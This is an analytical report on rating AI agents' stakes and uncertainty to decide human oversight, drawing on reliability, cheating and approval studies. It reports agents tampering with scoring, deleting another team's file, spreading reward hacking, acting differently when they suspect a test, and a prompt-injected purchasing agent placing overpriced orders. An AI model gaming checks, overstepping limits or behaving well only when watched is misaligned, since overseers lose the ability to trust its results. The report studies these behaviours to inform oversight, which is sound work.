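Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in outcome consistency, so the average isn't enough to rate uncertainty. Suppose each succeeds 80% of the time. The first always succeeds at eight of its ten tasks and always fails at the other two, so p is 1 or 0 for every task and its consistency is 1. The operator can keep it away from those two tasks and trust it with the rest. The second succeeds in four out of five runs on every task, so its consistency is only 0.36 and the operator can't predict which runs will fail.

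For safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtract the result from 1. Like expected loss, this score can be the same for rare, severe violations and more common, mild ones. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of them. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't offset a rare disaster. For a two-axis rating, it is simpler to split the safety score, counting the frequency of violations towards uncertainty and their severity towards stakes.

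Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as web research, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers. They ran each task five times, with the randomness setting (temperature) at zero where the model supported it. They also tried five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the data and made tools fail 20% of the time.

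Reliability improved only slightly over those two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, even though accuracy rose a lot. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, so an agent that could do a task often failed to do it again. Agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to tackle a problem. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. The clearest improvement was that recent models broke rules much less often. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

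The study used only two benchmarks, which cover a small sample of what agents do, and it used a language model to judge violations. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are a generation behind the current ones, so the scores may be out of date. The measures are still useful, and an operator could apply most of them by running each of its own tasks several times.

### Different agents, tasks and surroundings

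An operator needs to rate the uncertainty of each combination of agent and task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI safety company, lists how often 20 models cheat in the same 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs. The highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using.

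Cheating rates can differ even between versions of the same model. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1% (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%). A ranking of models on one kind of failure may also not hold for another. Faisal notes that Google's newest models did worse on cheating than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read.

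The rate of cheating also depends on the task. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested the model on a different benchmark and found an average rate of about 10%, with hardly any cheating in most settings and a lot in two of them. The average would badly mislead an operator whose task resembled one of those two. peralice calls the findings very tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

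Uncertainty about an agent also depends on the other agents it works with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Having an AI reviewer reject the teammate's cheat helped only partly, as 34% of agents still cheated afterwards. A low error rate for one agent working alone is therefore weak evidence of how a team of agents will behave.

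Adding a second agent as a checker may help less than expected from multiplying the two agents' error rates. If each agent makes a mistake in one case out of ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in one case out of a hundred. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their error rates is invalid.

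Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. If the operator changes the model, the instructions or a tool, the old evidence may no longer apply. An uncertainty rating can therefore go out of date as soon as a supplier updates its model.

### Checking the source of a success rate

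Suppose a vendor tells the water utility that its agent handles 90% of customer requests correctly. Funtowicz and Ravetz's NUSAP notation records how reliable such a number is. Funtowicz lists its five parts as the numeral, the unit, the spread, a qualitative assessment, and the pedigree, which describes how people produced the number.

The numeral is 90 and the unit is per cent of requests. The unit needs to be stated because a vendor could just as easily count tool calls, which can make an agent look more reliable. An agent that gets 99.9% of its calls right completes only about 88% of its tasks if each task takes 125 calls, any one error ruins the task and errors are independent.

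For the spread, suppose the vendor ran 100 requests five times each. If all 500 results were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points. But runs of the same request tend to have similar results. If they always had the same result, the vendor would have only 100 independent results, and the margin would be about 6 points. The assessment is a short verdict on the number. Funtowicz gives "optimistic" as an example, which seems fair for a figure in a sales pitch.

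Pedigree is a matrix that ranks the ways of doing each stage of the work from better to worse. The matrix below is a new one for agent success rates. In this example, the vendor took its requests from an electricity company's customers and compared the final state of each account with an answer key that nobody had audited. It used the same model and tools it is selling, but with different instructions, and it didn't publish its records.

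| Stage | Strong (2) | Middling (1) | Weak (0) | Vendor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of success | Right result, with no rule broken on the way | Right result | The agent reports that it has finished | 1 |
| Source of the tasks | Random sample of the operator's own work | Work from a similar organisation | Made-up examples | 1 |
| Checking | People audit both the answers and the agent's steps | A program uses an audited answer key | A program uses an unaudited answer key | 0 |
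| Match with the agent in use | Same model, tools and instructions | One of these differs | Several differ, or nobody recorded them | 1 |
| Tester | Someone with no interest in the result | The vendor, with open records | The vendor, without open records | 0 |
| Awareness of the test | The results come from ordinary work | The agent seldom suspects a test | The agent often suspects a test, or nobody looked | 0 |

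The vendor scores 3 out of 12, but the individual rows matter more than the total. Even a perfectly audited answer key is no help if the questions are about a different business from the one using the agent. It would be sensible to keep the uncertainty rating at medium or above while any row scores zero.

Careful checking can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study by the security company Dreadnode of 22 leading models on hacking exercises. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% after the researchers discounted passes that involved cheating, such as looking up the solution online. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in just 0.3% of the logs from a benchmark of this kind, though NIST cautioned that its method could miss cases. Poor checking can also make an agent look worse than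 it is. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, and the agents were noticeably more accurate on the 26 sound tasks.

In a comment under Funtowicz's guide, David Wojick, an analyst of policy debates, objected that people who disagree about a policy will also disagree about how uncertain the science is, so NUSAP scores will be as contested as everything else. The vendor and the utility may well score the matrix differently. But they can settle whether anyone audited the answer key more easily than whether 90% is a trustworthy figure.

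### Agents that suspect a test

The last row of the matrix is there because many recent models notice when someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. At that rate, only about 20 runs in a 500-run test would show how the model behaves when it doesn't consider that possibility.

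This matters because the model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one setting, but in only 7% when the instructions began by stating that the setting was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). This was a single setting designed to tempt the model, and an explicit announcement may have a stronger effect than a private suspicion. But if the effect is general, low rates of bad behaviour in tests will tend to understate the true rates.

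cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes up the difference between noticing a test and acting on it. Anthropic had examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, however, the company said almost nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Such questions are hard to settle even with full access to the records. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI repeated its security test, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether to credit better training or awareness of the test.

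This kind of doubt counts as methodological in the rating because the test differs from real use in a way that affects the result. Running the test more times makes the result more precise but doesn't remove that difference. An operator, unlike a benchmark designer, can go back and check a sample of the agent's ordinary work. The agent might behave as if it were being tested there too, but that would be part of how it normally works, so the sample would still show what the operator will get.

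### The agent's own confidence

Having the agent rate its own uncertainty would save a lot of trouble. Rabanser and colleagues tested something close to this by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task. Many of the earlier models were poorly calibrated, but recent ones were noticeably better, and Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. Calibration tended to be slightly worse on GAIA's harder tasks.

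Good calibration alone does not make an agent's confidence ratings useful for finding its mistakes. Suppose that an agent corrects 1,000 street names, gives each correction a confidence of 95%, and gets 950 right. Its calibration is perfect, but a clerk with time to check only 100 corrections cannot tell which ones to check, and will find about 5 of the 50 mistakes. Suppose instead that the agent gives 900 corrections a confidence of 99% and gets 891 right, and gives the other 100 a confidence of 59% and gets 59 right. It is just as well calibrated and makes the same number of mistakes, but the clerk will find 41 of them by checking the 100 low-confidence corrections.

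The second agent has better discrimination. In recent models, discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore warn that better calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can tell when it is likely to fail.

The agents in this study gave their confidence after finishing the task. That is fine for an edited street name, which someone can change back, but too late for an email that has been sent. An operator who wants to use confidence to decide whether an agent may start would have to test estimates made beforehand, which could be less accurate because the agent has not yet seen what the task involves.

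A confidence figure is also only as reliable as the agent's honesty and its understanding of what could go wrong. In some of peralice's tests, the numbers Fable 5.2 gave when describing its solution differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what the solution did. An agent that believes it is in a simulation can be quite sure that it is harming no one.

An agent's doubt is more useful than its confidence for rating a task's uncertainty. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices a gap in its reasoning and refers the matter to a person instead of inventing an answer. An agent that does this needlessly takes up a few minutes of somebody's time, whereas one that is wrongly confident could send a wrong notice to a whole district. An operator can therefore raise the uncertainty rating when an agent reports doubt, but should want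 outside evidence before lowering it.

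## From two ratings to a permission

Once an operator has rated a task's stakes and uncertainty, it needs a rule for turning the two ratings into a permission. The rule below takes its three zones and either-axis condition from Funtowicz and Ravetz. This report adds the use of those zones to decide how freely an AI agent may act, which Funtowicz and Ravetz might not agree with.

### The rule

1. Rate the stakes and the uncertainty of the whole task as low, medium or high.
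2. If either rating is high, the people affected review this class of task before the agent does any of it. They can approve it, reject it or attach conditions.
3. If neither rating is high but at least one is medium, an accountable person signs off on the agent's plan or action before it goes ahead.
4. If both ratings are low, the agent acts alone and the operator audits its work afterwards.

| | Low uncertainty | Medium uncertainty | High uncertainty |
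|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Extended peer review | Extended peer review | Extended peer review |
| Medium stakes | Sign-off | Sign-off | Extended peer review |
| Low stakes | Agent acts alone | Sign-off | Extended peer review |

In extended peer review, everyone with a stake in a task examines it before the agent starts and while the agent is in use. Each review covers a whole class of tasks, so the water utility would not have to gather residents every time its agent updated the pipe ranking. Under this rule, the agent could correct street names on its own, but a manager would sign off on each boil-water notice.

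Like the 1993 diagram, the grid has no place for refusal, which takes a further test.

### Comparing the cost of a check with what it saves

A simpler rule needs no post-normal science at all. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability p, and each error causes a loss L. Without a check, the expected loss per task is p × L. A reviewer who catches a share d of the errors reduces this to p × (1 − d) × L, but the check costs c. It is therefore worth doing when

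p × d × L > c.

The formula assumes that an error costs nothing to fix once someone has caught it, and that reviewers never block correct work.

A hypothetical benefits office uses an agent for three tasks, and its reviewers catch half of the agent's errors. The figures below are invented, but a 50% catch rate is plausible because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, depending on the approval screen.

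| Task | Chance of error (p) | Loss per error (L) | Cost of a check (c) | Saving per check (p × 50% × L) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format letters | 0.1% | €20 | €1 | €0.01 | No |
| Draft eligibility decisions | 3% | €500 | €5 | €7.50 | Yes |
| Stop payments for suspected fraud | 1% to 30% | €500 to €20,000 | €50 | €2.50 to €3,000 | Unclear |

For letters and eligibility decisions, the formula and the two ratings lead to the same permission. Formatting letters rates low on both axes, so the agent does it alone. Drafting eligibility decisions rates medium on both, so a caseworker would sign off on each draft. The office has tested the agent only on old cases, and a wrong decision could cost an applicant weeks of income. But the law fixes the income limit, and there is little honest disagreement about what a correct draft looks like.

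The formula can't settle whether the fraud task needs a check. The office might put the loss from a wrongly stopped payment at €500, mainly for staff time to restore it. A claimant who fell deep into debt, as many did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, could put it at €20,000. A check is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong more than 20% of the time at the lower figure, or more than 0.5% of the time at the higher one.

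People could also disagree about the error rate. It might be 1% if the office counts only the cases it loses on appeal, and 30% if it includes wrongly accused people who never appealed. More data would help once the office had chosen a definition, but the office couldn't use it to decide whose losses to count. Under the two ratings, this conflict makes the stakes high, so claimants would help review the task before the agent stopped any payments. The review wouldn't produce a correct value for L either, but the office would no longer choose the value alone.

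The closest published relative of the expected-loss rule comes from Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They write the average cost per action as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa),

where a is the share of actions the agent takes without review, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β represents how far errors spread through later actions that nobody reviews either. If errors don't spread (β = 0), the operator should review everything when h is more than c and nothing when it is less. If they do spread, the best share can lie in between, at (c − h) ÷ 2βh. With β at 1.5 and h at 30% of the cost of a review, the agent should take about 78% of its actions alone. With h at 80% of that cost, the share falls to about 8%.

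The β term represents something the simple formula leaves out. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that reads a vendor's web page containing hidden instructions to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one. The orders also hurt the rival vendor, which had no part in the decision to use an agent, so even buying office supplies raises the question of whose losses count.

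They acknowledge two limits to their model. Where the law requires a human decision, the agent's share is zero whatever the cost. Their example is decisions with legal effects on a person under European data protection law, which could well include stopping a benefit. They also say that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, so the percentages illustrate the shape of the trade-off but are no guide to setting up a real agent.

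### Payroll and brainstorming

Because one high rating is enough to require a review, the two-rating rule could require far too many reviews. Routine payroll doesn't need one, because the calculation is well understood and the stakes are only medium. If an agent pays 2,000 people the wrong amount, some of them will miss their rent, but the top stakes level depends on conflict, and the employer and its staff both want the pay to be right. The payroll manager therefore signs off on each run. The expected-loss formula can easily give the same answer. If a run has a 0.1% chance of an error costing €200,000, a check that catches half of such errors saves €100 on average, which is probably more than the manager's time costs.

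The complaint is stronger when a task is simple but people want different things from it. Publishing the salaries of named senior staff takes one lookup and one upload, and the agent is unlikely to get either wrong. The rule still requires a review because the staff and the public may disagree about whether to publish. That seems reasonable, since their disagreement wouldn't be about accuracy.

Reviewing a whole class of tasks also spreads the cost. A €20,000 review adds €0.40 to each of 50,000 tasks. For a task that comes up twice a year, the same review adds €10,000 each time in the first year, and the operator might sensibly leave the work to its staff.

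Brainstorming is a problem for the rule. An agent that suggests fifty names for a newsletter could produce almost anything, so nobody can list its possible failures in advance and the uncertainty is high. Yet it would be absurd to hold a public review of the suggestions. Writers on the precautionary principle have dealt with a similar difficulty. Aven (2011), in *On Different Types of Uncertainties in the Context of the Precautionary Principle*, argues that an uncertain threat should not be enough on its own to trigger the principle. The science policy researcher Andy Stirling (2016) explains in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* that the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration applies only where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage as well as a lack of scientific certainty.

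The permission rule therefore needs an exception that departs from the 1993 paper. When stakes are low and uncertainty is high, sign-off is enough, as long as the agent's tools cannot change anything until a person has read the result. This adds no work when the agent is brainstorming names, because whoever asked for them will read them anyway.

The condition about tools is necessary because an operator who can't list an agent's possible failures can't be sure the stakes are low. If the newsletter agent could also register web addresses and write to subscribers, its worst mistake might be much worse than a silly name. The operator would have to rate the stakes again, and a medium rating would again require a review.

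### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

The permission grid looks a lot like a risk matrix, the chart that many organisations use to turn a hazard's likelihood and severity into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can also put a smaller risk in a higher category than a larger one.

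Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on a project management blog, explains the argument. The post defines risk as probability multiplied by impact, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Combinations with the same risk lie on a downward-sloping curve. For example, a probability of 0.2 with an impact of 0.6 gives the same risk as 0.6 with 0.2. The matrix's cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so these curves cut across the cells, and no colouring can match the true ranking exactly.

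Cox therefore asks only that every risk in the top category (red) be larger than every risk in the bottom category (green). Even this rules out red cells in the lowest-probability column or the lowest-impact row. Suppose each axis has three equal intervals and the cell where both are low is green. A probability of 0.3 and an impact of 0.3 fall in that cell and give a risk of 0.09. A probability of 0.01 and an impact of 0.9 fall in the low-probability, high-impact cell and give a risk of 0.009. If that cell were red, some red risks would be a tenth the size of some green ones.

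Cox also requires that a small increase in probability and impact never take a hazard straight from green to red, and that equal risks get the same colour as far as the grid allows. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all the requirements. The five cells in the lowest row and column are green, the cell where both ratings are high is red, and the other three are yellow.

Before the brainstorming exception is applied, the permission grid is the exact reverse of this. The agent acts alone in one cell, needs sign-off in three, and needs a review in five. Anyone who used the grid to rank tasks by expected loss would make the errors Cox describes.

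However, Cox's theorem applies only if multiplying the two ratings gives the quantity that the colours are meant to rank. The uncertainty rating isn't a probability of error, since an agent with a high but well-measured error rate still gets a low uncertainty rating. The grid sorts tasks by who should judge them, so the theorem doesn't show that the grid is inconsistent.

Two of Cox's other criticisms do apply here. The ratings are subjective, and different users can give opposite ratings to the same risk. An operator could reduce this problem by having two people rate each task separately and using the higher rating, though this would mean more reviews. Cox also argues that matrix categories are not a sound basis for dividing up a budget. Similarly, an office with two reviewers and ninety tasks awaiting sign-off can't tell from the grid which tasks to check first. Expected loss is better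 for setting that order, at least where people agree on what counts as a loss.

Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when severe hazards are rare and mild ones common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, show how this happens using a two-by-two matrix and hazards whose frequency equals a constant minus their severity. Risk is frequency times severity. If the constant is 0.75 and each axis divides at 0.5, a hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15 and a risk of 0.09. The matrix rates it medium because its severity is above 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a larger risk, 0.14, but the matrix rates it low.

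Vatanpour and colleagues then tried a larger matrix on real data about 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, from Canadian reports covering 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category. Its low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. The ranking errors appeared only after they added hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. They recommend using risk matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them, which is of limited reassurance here because a permission rule does determine decisions.

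Practitioners have defended risk matrices on more modest grounds. Julian Talbot (2018) considers them very effective for getting timely results in a well-run workshop, though he accepts that inexperienced users, or users with an agenda, can produce misleading ratings. An operator that wants to save money on reviewers has such an agenda, so its ratings may be misleading.

Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, note that weather forecasters lack an objective way to evaluate warnings issued with a matrix, and propose a framework for doing so. An operator could do something similar by recording, for a year, how often tasks went wrong at each permission level. If the agent's unattended work caused more harm than the work people approved, something would be wrong with the ratings.

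### Stirling's uncertainty matrix

In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling proposes a different diagram, which has no axis for stakes. Its axes are how well people know the probabilities and how well they know the possible outcomes, which gives four states of knowledge. In *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP*, Wynne (2019) recalls first publishing the distinctions between three of these, risk, uncertainty and ignorance, in 1992, and describes ignorance as not even knowing the right questions to ask.

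The table below applies the four states to the benefits office.

| State | What people lack | Example at the benefits office | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Nothing important | Format letters, after staff have checked thousands | Calculate the expected loss |
| Uncertainty | The probabilities | Draft decisions in the first week of a new law | Compare the best and worst cases |
| Ambiguity | Agreement on what counts as a benefit or harm | Stop payments for suspected fraud | Have each group assess the options by its own criteria |
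| Ignorance | Some of the possible outcomes | Let a team of agents redesign how the office handles claims | Keep the change reversible and the old process running |

Stirling argues that experts too often treat all four states as risk, and supports this with 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave a tiny uncertainty range or none, but together their results spanned many orders of magnitude and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. The benefits office would have the same problem if it chose one pair of numbers for its fraud task and reported a saving of €40 per check.

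Stirling's matrix separates missing data from disagreement more clearly than the 1993 diagram, which puts both epistemological and ethical uncertainty at the far end of one axis. But the matrix has no stakes axis, so a dispute over the office's holiday rota is as ambiguous as one over stopping payments, and an operator can't use the matrix to decide how much trouble to take over each.

Stirling wants advisers to present several reasonable interpretations along with the assumptions behind each. When Stirling and colleagues did this for genetically modified crops, civil servants said the results would be "absolutely no use" in practical policy-making, but the minister in charge, Mo Mowlam, liked having the alternatives laid out. One minister's reaction is weak evidence, though Stirling also points to the Bank of England, whose interest rate committee publishes its members' differing recommendations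 and still sets a rate. Reviewers of an agent could likewise record their disagreements and reach a decision.

The risk researcher Ortwin Renn, who reviewed one of Stirling's papers on precaution, found the argument for matching methods to states of knowledge convincing. He thought standard probability models might suit problems of risk and, to a lesser degree, uncertainty. The matrix may therefore be most useful after the two ratings have determined who should examine a task, because its four states help those people choose a method.

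### Whether a guide to policy science can license an action

One could object that this relies too heavily on post-normal science, because a good way of reviewing the evidence on sea-level rise doesn't establish that an agent may stop one household's payment.

Much of this objection is correct. A benefits office gets its power to stop payments from the law, and no rating can add to it. The rule can only restrict what the office's agent does within that power. Even good evidence about how often the agent is right does not show that a particular household has committed fraud.

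But the rule is less remote from policy than the objection suggests, because it applies to classes of task. A class such as stopping payments for suspected fraud may go on for years and affect thousands of people who disagree about how to do it. Researchers have also applied the zones to smaller things than global problems. Kovacic and Biggeri report that Haklay and colleagues used them to make sense of different types of citizen science, and found that most initiatives belonged in applied science or professional consultancy. However, that work classified research projects, so it doesn't show that the zones are useful for setting permissions.

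Critics have made a related complaint about the precautionary principle, asking how serious "serious" damage has to be. Stirling replies that no general legal principle can decide cases by its wording alone. Proportionality and cost-effectiveness are just as vague until someone adds methods and procedures. The permission rule needs the same kind of detail. A review might allow the agent to suspend payments only when two independent records show that a claimant has moved abroad, and only for a week. The agent has to ask a person before taking any action outside those conditions, since nobody has reviewed it.

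This answer works poorly for tasks that come up only once. In an emergency with no precedent, there is no class of tasks to review and no time for a review. The operator would have to leave the decision to a person with the authority to make it, and the 1993 diagram is little help to that person because it has no axis for urgency.

### Changing zones in Utah's prescribing pilot

Funtowicz and Ravetz expected issues to move between zones as evidence and debate accumulated. An agent's permissions should be able to change too, and the schedule of a pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026 includes such changes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the state is letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.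 Utah was already letting another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, which is easier because the patient is already taking the drug.

| Patients | What a physician does | Nearest permission under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Sign-off |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | Agent acts alone, with a thorough audit |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Agent acts alone, with a lighter audit |

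The pilot was not designed with this rule in mind, and whether it follows the rule depends on how the stakes are rated. There is little conflict, because patients and physicians both want clear skin. If the short list of treatments also keeps mistakes minor, the stakes are low, and the schedule fits the rule as uncertainty falls from medium to low. Someone more worried about allergic reactions, or about the system mistaking a more serious condition for acne, could rate the stakes medium. The rule would then require a physician to approve every prescription, however good the evidence became, and Utah's schedule would be more permissive than the rule.

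Data from the first 500 patients could put an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So if a physician found no errors in the first 100 patients, one could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. These figures are calculations, not reported results from the pilot.

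The lower limit changes the result of the expected-loss formula. Suppose a physician's check costs $5 and catches half of all errors. At an error rate of 3%, the check is worthwhile if an error causes a loss of more than about $333. At 0.6%, that threshold rises to about $1,667. Dropping the approval step could therefore be sensible where an error would cause mild skin irritation, but a mistake where it would put a patient in hospital.

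A clean record would still not rule out rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 had a severe reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 500 patients. The record would also lose much of its value if the company changed the model. If an update raised the error rate to 3%, a weekly sample of 20 prescriptions would have only a 46% chance of including any errors. After a major update, it would be safer to return the uncertainty rating to medium and have physicians approve prescriptions again for a while.

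Evidence of this kind mostly affects a task's uncertainty rating. The utility's pipe ranking would remain a high-stakes task no matter how accurate the agent became. Its stakes could fall if the residents agreed on a principle, such as putting homes with small children first, and the agent only had to apply it.

The limits of 3% and 0.6% also assume that physicians notice every error. If they caught only half, the same clean record would be compatible with error rates of up to about 6% after 100 patients and 1.2% after 500.

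## Human sign-off and how often it catches errors

How well sign-off works depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of errors that the reviewer notices and stops. The benefits office example used an assumed catch rate of 50%. Recent experiments suggest the rate can be far lower when people approve one action after another.

### Forms of sign-off

An operator can ask a person to check an agent's work at several points.

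| When the person checks | What the person sees | What the person may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | One command, message or payment | How it fits with earlier actions |
| Before the work starts | The agent's plan | Departures from the plan |
| At checkpoints | The steps since the last check | Problems that only show up later |
| Before the result takes effect | The finished letter, list or file | How the agent produced it |
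| Afterwards | A sample of completed work | Everything outside the sample |

Checking a sample afterwards is an audit, because the work has already gone ahead. Checking the final result counts as sign-off only if the agent's tools hold it as a draft until someone approves it. For example, a manager can sign off on a boil-water notice only before it is sent to the district.

Reviewers can sometimes edit an agent's proposed action as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. With "user confirmation", a person approves the proposed action as it stands. With "return of control", the person can change the details or add information first, so a manager who notices a missing street can add it.

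However, many approval prompts show too little for anyone to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

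### What professional judgement should add

Sign-off belongs to the framework's middle zone, professional consultancy. Funtowicz and Ravetz expect a professional in this zone to be ready for new and unexpected situations and to bear responsibility for how they turn out. Ravetz (2016), in *Democratizing Science in an Age of Uncertainty*, gives the example of surgeons, who have plenty of science and equipment to draw on but know that an operation can bring serious surprises. Surgeons must be ready to recognise their own ignorance.

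A person reviewing an agent's work should therefore do more than look for typos. The manager who reads the boil-water notice should recognize if this contamination is unlike earlier cases, know what the utility and its customers need from the notice, and be accountable for the decision to send it.

Funtowicz and Ravetz also distinguish the consultant, who serves a client, from the employed "expert", whose role depends on the employer's interest. Most people who approve an agent's work are employees, and their employer may mainly want the agent to keep working. These reviewers will find it hard to exercise professional judgement unless they have the time and freedom to reject the agent's work.

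### Anthropic's test of manual approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

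The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

People also added little to the automated check. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. If people's mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116. The commands that the check missed seem to have been hard for people too.

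Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It published them when it made auto mode the default for most of its subscribers, and it advertises that business customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. The setting was also artificial, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. The owner of a company's main database would probably be more careful.

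Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, but their only task was to review requests, half of which were unsafe. The testers were in the middle of a coding job and saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Most everyday approval is closer to the testers' situation.

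In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. Someone may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they have spotted a danger. But knowing what the client wants is part of professional judgement, and people seem to use that judgement far more when they review a plan.

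### What a check is worth at these rates

The expected-loss formula shows how much the catch rate matters. Suppose each check costs $1 and each action has a 0.1% chance of an error that costs $10,000, for an expected loss of $10 per action.

| Check | Catch rate | Expected saving | Saving after the $1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, average | 13.6% | $1.36 | $0.36 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
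| Automated check | 89% | $8.90 | $7.90 |

Human sign-off is worth its cost only if it catches more than 10% of errors. A reviewer who meets that threshold in the morning may fall below it by the afternoon.

Adding a person after the automated check would have stopped another 6 of the 1,053 commands, which is worth about six cents per action here. If an error cost $1 million, the same improvement would be worth $5.70 per action, more than the second check would cost. Six cases is a small sample, but the result fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems.

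The benefits office would also have to reconsider. A €5 check of each eligibility decision saved €7.50 at a 50% catch rate, but would save only €2.04 at 13.6%. To break even, the check would have to catch at least a third of errors. A caseworker reading a whole draft might well catch that many, but the office would need to test it.

### How the automated checks work

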